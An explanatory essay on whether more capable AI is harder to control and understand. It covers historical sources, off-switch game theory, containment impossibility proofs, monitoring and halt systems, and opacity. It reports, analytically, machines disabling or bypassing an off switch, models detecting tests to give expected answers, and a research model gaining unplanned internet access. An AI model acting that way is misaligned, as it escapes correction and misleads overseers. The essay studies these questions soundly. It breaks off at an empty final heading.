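# Whether more capable AI would be harder to control and understand, and the autonomy argument for human-centric AI

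## What is the autonomy argument, and where did it come from?

The autonomy argument for human-centric AI is that as automated decision systems grow more capable, people find it harder to control them and to understand what they produce, and so lose some of their autonomy. The conclusion of the argument is that designers should build AI around people. A handful of mathematicians, psychologists and computer scientists had published nearly all the parts of this argument by 1976, before most of the technology it now concerns existed.

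Suppose someone asks a bank for a loan to buy a delivery van. The clerk types the applicant's income, debts and address into a form, and a scoring system rejects the application. When the applicant asks why, the clerk doesn't know, because the screen shows only a score and a cut-off. The clerk also can't overrule the system or say what the applicant would have to change to get a different answer next year. Head office bought the system from a supplier whose engineers fitted it to the records of past loans. Those engineers could describe how they fitted it, but probably couldn't explain this refusal. Nobody has behaved badly, and the refusal may even be right, if the applicant would have failed to repay. Still, the applicant's plan has ended for a reason that neither the applicant nor the clerk can state, check or argue with.

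### The five steps

The argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. The more capable an automated system is, the harder people find it to control.
2. The more capable it is, the harder people find it to understand the system and its results.
3. People need control and understanding in order to be autonomous.
4. Autonomy matters enough to shape how people design AI.
5. So AI should be human-centric.

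A critic can reject any one of these steps and accept the rest. Against step 1, a more capable system may follow the bank's instructions better than a crude one. Against step 2, it may be able to give the clerk reasons where the older system gave only a number. Against step 3, borrowers seldom knew how human loan officers reached their decisions either, and people board aircraft they cannot explain without feeling less autonomous. Against step 4, cheap credit and fewer mistaken refusals may be worth more than an applicant's understanding of the reasons. Step 5 depends on the unstated premise that human-centric design would give people back the control and understanding they had lost. A legal right of appeal or a ban on automated lending might protect the applicant better than any design.

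Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims, so experiments and the historical record can count for or against them. Step 3 is mostly a claim about what autonomy is, and step 4 is a value judgement. If only one of the first two steps is true, step 3 still implies a loss of autonomy, though perhaps a smaller one. The argument needs both of the later steps, however. Without step 3, a machine that nobody can stop or understand might still be dangerous, but the danger would have to be described in terms of deaths or money, and the case for human-centric AI would need a different basis.

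### What the terms mean

Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop a system so that what happens follows people's decisions. The clerk can switch off the terminal, but that does not get a refused loan approved, so the clerk has very little control. Opacity means that people cannot find out why a system produced its output. Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act by their own values, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs without supervision, but that is machine independence, and more of it may well mean less autonomy for the people nearby. Human-centric AI, or human-centred AI, is designed to extend people's abilities and keep them in charge. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

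Understanding is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means grasping why a system gave an output, or why a result is true, well enough to predict, question and use it. The standard has to be practical, because nobody would ever have had autonomy if it required complete understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people always understand a thing at a certain level. An actuary uses mathematical tools without knowing their foundations, and anyone who gives change uses arithmetic without knowing its axioms. His grandchild, the programmer Natalie, reproduces the passage on a blog.

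It also matters what a person is trying to understand. The supplier's engineers may understand the system, including what data went in and how the fitting procedure turned them into a score. The clerk wants to understand one output, this refusal. Someone could also understand why the result is true, here that this applicant would probably not repay, by reading the applicant's accounts and without knowing anything about the machine. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. A lecture slide on Weizenbaum's book, the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. A person may know how it works and still not know the reason for a particular move against Kasparov. A person can also understand a result without knowing how the program works. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes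 Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics that rested on explicit theory. Programming errors aside, a user who thought one of its results was wrong was disputing the mathematics, and could do so without examining the program.

The autonomy of three groups is at stake. People whom a decision concerns, such as the applicant, could lose the chance to contest it or plan around it. People who decide with AI, such as the clerk, could lose the use of their own judgement, since they put their name to answers they cannot assess. Whole societies could lose their say over how such decisions are made. If every bank in a country bought the same scoring system, criteria that no citizen had chosen or debated would determine who could start a business there, and nobody could see this from a single refusal. A measure that helps one group may not help another. If a bank lets its clerks overrule the score,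 the clerks gain control, but the applicant's result depends on which clerk is at the counter. Making the clerk's screen more pleasant to use doesn't help an applicant who never sees it.

### Where the argument came from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that learning machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. He was answering a belief of the time that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that chose moves by giving weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. Between games, it reviewed the record and adjusted the weights to match what had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written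 it. Wiener's claim is weaker than step 1, because although the programmer could not foresee the moves, they could switch the machine off at any time, and it could do nothing except move checkers.

His argument about time is better. People may in principle be able to understand every part of any machine they make, but doing so could take years, and the machine may have finished its task long before then. Their criticism would come too late to matter. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator, just as a driver who reacts too slowly can crash a car that has no intelligence at all.

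Wiener also treated understanding as part of control. To stop a machine in time, a person needs a way to stop it and must know when to do so. He compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, even though the off switch worked throughout. If this is right, steps 1 and 2 are less separate than the numbering suggests, because whatever makes a system harder to understand also makes it harder to control.

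The bottle factory did exactly what its owner had asked. Wiener concluded that before people give a purpose to a machine that acts quickly and irrevocably, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. He also worried that people want their machines to be both intelligent and subservient, when complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. His example was the clever Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman master, who must often have dominated his master rather than obeyed him. The analogy is suggestive, but it assumes that the machine has wishes of its own, as the slave did, and the bottle factory ruined its owner without having any.

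Two months earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed something close to step 5 in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), for reasons that had little to do with autonomy. In 1957 he had kept a log of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on getting ready to think: hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other researchers' measurements into comparable form. He also found that his choice of what to work on depended to an embarrassing degree on what was clerically feasible. He was the only subject, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. If his log was at all typical, such a partnership would widen the range of things a person could choose to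 do, which is still the optimistic part of the case for human-centric AI.

Licklider also described a worse arrangement between people and machines. Some large information and control systems had been intended to be fully automatic but fell short, and their human operators were left with whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate. Those people were there "more to help than to be helped". He didn't expect the partnership he favoured to last, either. He conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, allowed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". This early case for keeping people in charge was therefore a case for an interim arrangement, and it contains no account of what should happen afterwards.

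The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Whether that led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to make them aim to serve people. Good tightened this reasoning in a later paper. In a passage that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, roughly what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need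 ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Under that proviso, people would have to trust the machine's own instructions for controlling it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, also gives step 2 an extreme form. He expected a theory of the brain to partly explain the first such machine, but machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. Even so, the same summary begins by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge complained that Good had stopped short of the disturbing conclusion that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

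Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, thought ordinary software development had already made computer systems opaque. In his 1972 article, he described the programs that governments and armies relied on, including target selection systems used in Vietnam, as patchworks of technique with no explicable theory beneath them. Teams built them over many years, and by the time they came into use, most of the original programmers had left and no person or small group could still follow the systems' inner workings. He quoted Wiener's remarks on late understanding and said that this situation had arrived. As a result, decisions rested on rules that no one knew explicitly, and the rules became immune to change because anyone who altered a system they did not understand would probably break it.

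Weizenbaum then made an argument similar to step 3. When no human is responsible for "what the machine says", people have no theory to disagree with and no basis for a challenge. His father used to settle arguments by declaring "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree. The loan applicant can do none of this. Weizenbaum also feared for whole societies, which might pass such systems from one generation to the next, expanding them but never revising them, until what counted as a fact was permanently fixed.

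His version of step 2 differs from the modern one, though. He blamed the trouble on size, haste and staff turnover, and did not think it inevitable. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes him as holding that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. The bank's scoring system does poorly by that test, since a formula fitted to past repayments usually contains no theory of why people default. His student Ronni Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, added that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is looking at it and what they need to do. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also wrote that people who depend on a complex system's output can either redo the computer's work themselves or accept what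 it gives them, and that they mostly accept it.

Weizenbaum's own conclusion was harsher than step 5. In the 1976 book, as *The Limits of Computation* quotes it, he allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some right, but always on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that people ought not to give computers such tasks. A reader who agrees with him accepts step 4 so fully that human-centric design begins to seem inadequate, and would keep computers out of some decisions altogether.

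Horvitz and West state the current form of the worry in *A narrowing window to understand AI* (June 2026) and distinguish three kinds of opacity. Their title implies that the chance to understand AI is still open but shrinking, whereas Weizenbaum wrote about systems that had already passed beyond their users' understanding.

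## Does greater capability make AI systems harder to control?

Step 1 of the argument is that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to control. Much of the literature is instead about whether anyone could control a superintelligence perfectly. Even if no one could, it would not follow that control gets harder as capability increases. Control also has several parts, as in the example of the bank clerk's useless off switch, and capability need not affect them equally. Greater capability tends to make a system harder to direct and correct, unless its designers take steps to counter this. The case that it makes a system harder to stop is weaker, at least for present systems.

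### Speed and volume

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent reads accounts, writes to applicants and releases money, taking 600 actions an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check only 120 an hour, leaving 480 unchecked. The bank would need five reviewers for each agent, even if none of them tired or fell into the habit of approving everything. The agent would also have to wait for them, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

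Checking a random fifth of the actions works fairly well against repeated mistakes. If ten actions in an hour were wrong, the reviewer would have about an 89 per cent chance of looking at at least one of them. For a single disastrous payment, the chance is only 20 per cent. The bank could hold large payments for approval and let the rest through, but someone would have to know in advance which actions are dangerous, which is difficult when the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless.

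A system can make many decisions without being very capable. A spam filter makes far more decisions an hour than this agent, and few people worry about controlling it. Capability matters because people give more capable systems longer and more varied tasks, and because each action may take longer to judge. If the reviewer needed two minutes per action, 95 per cent of actions would go unreviewed. But a more capable agent might make fewer mistakes or need fewer actions. The bank could also use a second AI system to review the first, though its staff would then have to control the second system.

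### Variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on regulation that does not depend on speed. He imagined a table in which each row is a disturbance that could upset what a regulator is trying to maintain, each column is a response the regulator can make, and each cell is the resulting outcome. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. The regulator sees the disturbance, then picks a response, trying to keep the number of different outcomes small.

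Take 12 disturbances and 3 responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column and so at most 3 times in the table, which means that it can cover at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. Covering all 12 therefore takes at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. With variety measured in logarithms, it becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

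and here log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Under Ashby's assumption, only more responses can bring the minimum down, and holding things to a single outcome would take 12 of them. He drew the consequence for dictators, too: as far as regulation went, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power".

Ashby's law holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. The law might seem to apply to AI oversight, since a more capable agent can do more kinds of things while its overseers can still only approve or reject its actions or stop it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites the law among his reasons for thinking that people could not fully control a superintelligence.

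But Ashby's assumption fails for a working off switch. The "stop" column holds the same outcome in all 12 rows, so one response deals with every disturbance. The law therefore limits how finely people can steer an agent, but not whether they can halt it. Passive barriers help in a similar way. Ashby extended the law to tables in which each outcome appears several times in a column, and if each appears twice, the minimum in the example falls from four outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, treats this effect as buffering and subtracts it from the variety the regulator must handle. If the bank's agent has no access to the payment system, a class of disturbances never reaches the bank's money, so nobody has to respond to them.

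An AI might also supply the responses in Ashby's law of requisite variety, rather than the disturbances. Ashby described a controller who sets a target and a regulator that obeys the controller and absorbs the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. By the same law, a bank whose agent can counter 12 kinds of fraud has more control over its affairs than one whose agent can counter 3. Extra capability reduces people's control when it adds disturbances and increases it when it adds responses on their behalf. Which of these happens depends on whether the system pursues the target that people set, and counting disturbances and responses can't determine that.

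### Predicting a better player

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could predict its every decision, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but by definition nobody is. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play as well by making the predicted moves. The argument seems sound for people who predict by their own thinking, and it supports the claim that the wider the gap in skill, the more moves the weaker player will fail to foresee.

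To control a system, people need to predict its general behavior and results rather than each action. Someone watching Deep Blue could not have named its next move, but could have been sure that the move would be legal and fairly confident that Deep Blue would beat most opponents. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. When people know a system's aim, greater capability can make the result easier to predict, because a strong player wins more reliably than a weak one. But if they are mistaken about the aim, a more capable system will more reliably produce a result they didn't expect, as a faster version of Wiener's bottle factory might have done for its owner.

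### A general test for harm

The best-known impossibility result comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. It builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If there were such a decider, a programmer could write a program that runs the decider on itself and then does the opposite of the answer. Alfonseca and colleagues reason from there:

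1. Suppose someone has a general harm test. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it is sealed off. So the new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
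4. Apply the harm test to the new program. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. The harm test would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since no program can do that, there is no general harm test.

Containing a system here means preventing it from acting when it would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise. That requires a test for harm, and because no general test exists, there is no general method of containment. The result applies to superintelligence if such a system could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and if at least one harmful act is open to it.

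The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. An ordinary computer can also run any program, if one ignores the limits of its memory, so there is no general harm test for phone apps either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, writing that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and are confident for all practical purposes. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support this doubt, because it applies equally to programs of any intelligence. It is therefore poor evidence for step 1.

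The theorem is also about the worst case. It rules out a test that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about some. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm may still answer the halting problem correctly for some inputs. Engineers don't have to run arbitrary programs, and can write one in which every loop has a fixed number of rounds, so that a checker can confirm from the code that it will stop. They can also let the checker answer "don't know" and refuse to run any program it can't clear. This would be safe, but it would block many harmless programs, so it would not be containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Engineers already formally verify restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling software. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks full control of advanced AI is impossible,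 notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs and that people can verify and fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would defeat the purpose, because a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. That is an engineering judgement, and designers may be able to avoid the problem by leaving the AI itself unrestricted and verifying only the small program that passes its actions to the outside world. At the bank, this program could block any payment above a set sum, and it would be easy to check. But a rule that blocks everything harmful would be very hard to write, and probably harder if the system were more capable, because it could do harm in ways nobody had thought to list.

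### Is there a trade-off between control and safety?

Yampolskiy's central argument is that people can't have both control and safety. He illustrates four kinds of control with how a self-driving car might treat the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout. Explicit control lets people give foolish or malicious orders, while delegated control may protect them but means they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He also sketches two curves that show machine independence rising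 and human control falling as capability increases.

His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders the AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. This shows that no system can follow every possible order, but a soldier couldn't follow that one either. Nobody has lost control in this case, because the order contains no decision that the machine could carry out.

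The car example counts against the two curves. A passenger who asks the car to stop on a highway almost certainly wants it to stop somewhere safe. The car needs to be able to recognise a safe place, so moving from explicit to implicit control requires more capability and gives the passenger more control over what happens. The passenger clearly loses control only when the car takes them to the gym, and that happens because somebody designed it to act without orders. A car that can judge what exercise its passenger needs can also wait for an instruction. Yampolskiy gives no measurements behind the curves, so they illustrate his claim but don't support it.

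Part of the trade-off remains. When a person gives a harmful order, the system must either carry it out or refuse, and better design cannot remove that conflict. Speed limiters in lorries already raise the same conflict, but a more capable system can do more damage by obeying. Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard, since he denies that people can have both control and safety with 100 per cent certainty. He accepts that they could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial at limited risk, which many advocates of human-centric AI would settle for.

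### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumptions behind most of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because the idea conflates intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans, they argue, owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. Similarly, whether an AI system can move a bank's money depends on its access to the accounts, not on its intelligence. If so, greater capability threatens control mainly through the powers people give AI systems, and people can choose to give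 them fewer.

People can also control a system without understanding it. *AI as Normal Technology* describes methods that go well beyond having a person approve each decision, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its job requires. Another is the circuit breaker, which cuts off a process when some measured quantity passes a limit. A household fuse works this way, protecting the house from a faulty toaster even if nobody learns what the fault was. The bank could similarly set a daily ceiling on lending. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

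The distinction between intelligence and power is a good one, and it removes much of the force of the arguments from prediction and computability. But greater intelligence can lead to greater power. A capable system is of little use without permissions, so people tend to grant it more, and competition adds to the pressure to do so. The system may also do more with the permissions it has, for instance by finding a flaw in the software that enforces its limits. How well a lending limit works therefore depends on how accurately the bank has judged what the agent can do.

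Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but not superintelligent, and say they do not know what comes after it. They expect transformative effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to build controls. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far AI could change human life. If the critic is right, fuses and audits may still be the right kind of control but may not be ready in time.

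### Stopping without understanding

OpenAI is a test case for this approach because in 2026 it repeatedly stopped systems it did not fully understand. In August it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that pause and the safeguards now in place, including training without live internet access.

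One of these safeguards is a central halt system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes as connected to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself goes down. People can use it without knowing why a model did something. It is a circuit breaker with a fail-safe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

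The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. An agent taking 600 actions an hour would take about six more in that time. It could take hundreds before anyone noticed a problem, which is the predicament of Wiener's patient with ataxia. Problems may also be getting harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

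Stopping is also expensive. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a paused training run produces nothing. The company eventually has to restart, and for that it needs a reason to think the trouble won't recur. OpenAI can stop its models without understanding them very well, but it needs to understand them better to run them with confidence. It would like to have safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That is close to step 1, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to say the opposite.

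### A machine that is unsure what people want

An off switch works only if the machine doesn't disable it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A more capable machine would presumably be better at disabling switches. Russell proposes giving the machine the objective of doing what is best for a person, while leaving it uncertain about what that is. He and his colleagues modeled this as a game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016).

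In the game, the machine moves first and has three options. It can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the machine has only probabilities for that value.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine waits and the person judges perfectly, the good action goes ahead and the person blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The machine therefore does better for the person by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the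 machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the person blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e. With an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 6.8, still well above the 4 from acting without waiting. At one third, the two options are worth the same, and above one third the machine serves the person better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

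The same sum shows what happens as the machine's proposals improve:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Error rate at which the reason to wait is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

When the machine is right 99 times in 100, a person who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time is no longer worth consulting. A more capable machine's proposals are probably also harder to judge, so the person's error rate may well rise. Control in this game depends on understanding, because the person's use of the switch affects the machine's choice only if it carries information, and someone who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one has none to give. A machine of this kind bypasses people only when doing so is better for them by their own standards, which is some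 comfort, but they have still lost control. Whether that matters when the results are good is the question in steps 3 and 4.

For the case in which the machine's estimate of the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's actual value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the machine's estimate is very uncertain and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones. It isn't worthwhile when the expected gain or loss is large and the person often overrules the machine for no good reason. Yampolskiy quotes a criticism that the analysis of imperfect people relies on unrealistic assumptions, including a bell curve.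 The calculations in the table don't use a bell curve, and the reason to wait disappears there too.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the machine more uncertain, because past a certain point it no longer has a good idea of which actions to propose and becomes less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They concluded that incentives for human oversight are likely to be harder to create as decisions become more complex. This finding supports step 1 more directly than any of the impossibility proofs do, and they reached it while proposing a solution.

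They also name a weakness in the solution, which is that the machine in the game can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person first communicate a preference, from which the machine estimates what they want. It reaches a similar conclusion. With a fully rational person, the machine never disables the switch. With an imperfect one, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. All these results concern machines whose designers have succeeded in giving them the aim of serving the person. A machine with a fixed and mistaken objective still has its original reason to disable the switch, however good the person's judgement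 is.

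## Does greater capability make AI systems and their results harder to understand?

In the off-switch game, a person who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one has no useful control over the machine. Step 2 of the autonomy argument is that greater capability puts more people in that position, because it makes both AI systems and their results harder to understand. A system's capability is only loosely linked to how hard it is to understand, since some weak systems are opaque and some strong ones are not. The best test so far of whether results become harder to understand is the mathematics of 2026. A computer could confirm an AI-written proof within a day, but people needed weeks or months to understand one, and they have hardly begun to understand some of them.

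### Why a network is opaque when anyone can read its numbers

The bank's scoring system might once have been a short formula that added two points for every thousand pounds of income and subtracted thirty for each missed payment. Each number applied to a named item, such as income, so a clerk who had the formula could work out why it refused someone. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, multiplies the applicant's details by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats the process over many layers. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs match past cases. An engineer can read every weight, but nobody chose any of them for a reason, and none has a label.

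Large AI models are hard to understand partly because of their size. Someone who read one weight per second would need more than 3,000 years to read 100 billion of them. But even a tiny network can be hard to interpret. Suppose a network has only two internal units, and training has led it to track three facts about an applicant: a young business, seasonal income and a recent move. Because it has fewer units than facts, the network stores the facts as three directions, 120 degrees apart. A young business adds (1, 0) to the two units, seasonal income adds (−0.5, 0.87), and a recent move adds (−0.5, −0.87). If both units are at 0, either none of the facts is true or all three are. If the first is at −0.5, the applicant may have seasonal income or may have just moved, and only the second unit's value distinguishes the two. The arithmetic is simple, but neither unit stands for anything a person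 would name. Researchers call this way of storing facts superposition, and it works well as long as the facts seldom occur together. Large networks appear to do it across thousands of units, and researchers studying them don't start with a list of the facts.

Learning alone doesn't make a system hard to understand. Wiener's checkers program also adjusted its own weights, but its programmer had tied each weight to a named factor, such as mobility, so anyone could see how much that factor had come to count.

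In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated the technical cause of opacity from two simpler ones. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, and most people can't read code even when it is public. The technical cause is a mismatch between how machine learning computes and how people reason. Burrell's example was a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person might tell an 8 from a 3 by looking for closed loops, but the network doesn't divide the task into steps like that.

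Much of the loan applicant's trouble has simpler causes, namely secrecy and lack of training. Head office could publish what it knows about the scoring system, and some training in statistics would help the clerk. The University of Oxford's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* makes this point about AI in general and adds that a system can be scrutinised even if it is hard to explain fully. Engineers can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. These causes have little to do with capability, except that a company has more reason to keep a valuable system secret.

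Technical opacity depends more on how engineers build a system than on how capable it is. A network that reads postcodes is limited by current standards but opaque in Burrell's sense. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, yet its engineers had written most of its rules for judging a position themselves. If people could write a program by hand that translated novels or proved theorems, it might be fairly easy to understand. But nobody knows how to write one, and engineers have got their most capable systems by training ever larger networks. So step 2 is roughly true of the systems people build, although greater capability doesn't necessarily make a system harder to understand.

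### Three ways in which opacity may be growing

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think AI systems are becoming harder to understand. They ask only that people understand these systems well enough for meaningful oversight, not that they understand every line of code or every weight. In an editorial quoted in Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), they fear dependence on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". They describe operational, interactional and behavioural opacity.

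Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems in repeated cycles. Horvitz and West, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, say these cycles "can outpace human understanding". The bank's suppliers couldn't explain a particular refusal, but they could at least describe how they had fitted the formula. If an AI system had chosen the data, the design and the tests, they might be unable to do even that, much like Weizenbaum's programmers, who inherited code from colleagues long gone. AI systems already do part of this work. It is less clear whether this makes the resulting systems harder to understand, because people never understood the weights of the networks they designed themselves. An AI system could also keep better notes than a departing programmer. Horvitz and West make a similar proposal, that systems which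 contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

Interactional opacity concerns AI agents that talk to each other. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about a question concerning the equations of fluid flow, reports that the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 running at once and sent 2.7 million messages in less than four days. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, to read them all. The researchers did pass useful ideas from one group of agents to another, but they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pick out and condense those ideas, so they were relying on an AI system's summary of what other AI systems had written.

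The Navier–Stokes case is good evidence that there is too much for people to read. It isn't evidence for or against Horvitz and West's other prediction, that communication between agents will drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any messages that a person couldn't have followed. The difference matters because sampling and summaries help when there is too much to read, but not when nobody can read any of it.

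The behavioural kind is a growing imbalance in knowledge. An AI system that stays with a person for years can build a detailed model of their likes and fears, while the person learns little about the system. This gap can widen even if people's understanding of AI doesn't fall, and advertisers have long known more about their customers than the customers know about them. A related worry, which bears more directly on step 2, is that models that can detect when someone is testing them may give the answers the testers expect. People would then lose a way of learning about a system without looking inside it. In TechRadar's account, Horvitz and West present most of this as something that could happen, along with their suggestion that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

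### Checking without understanding

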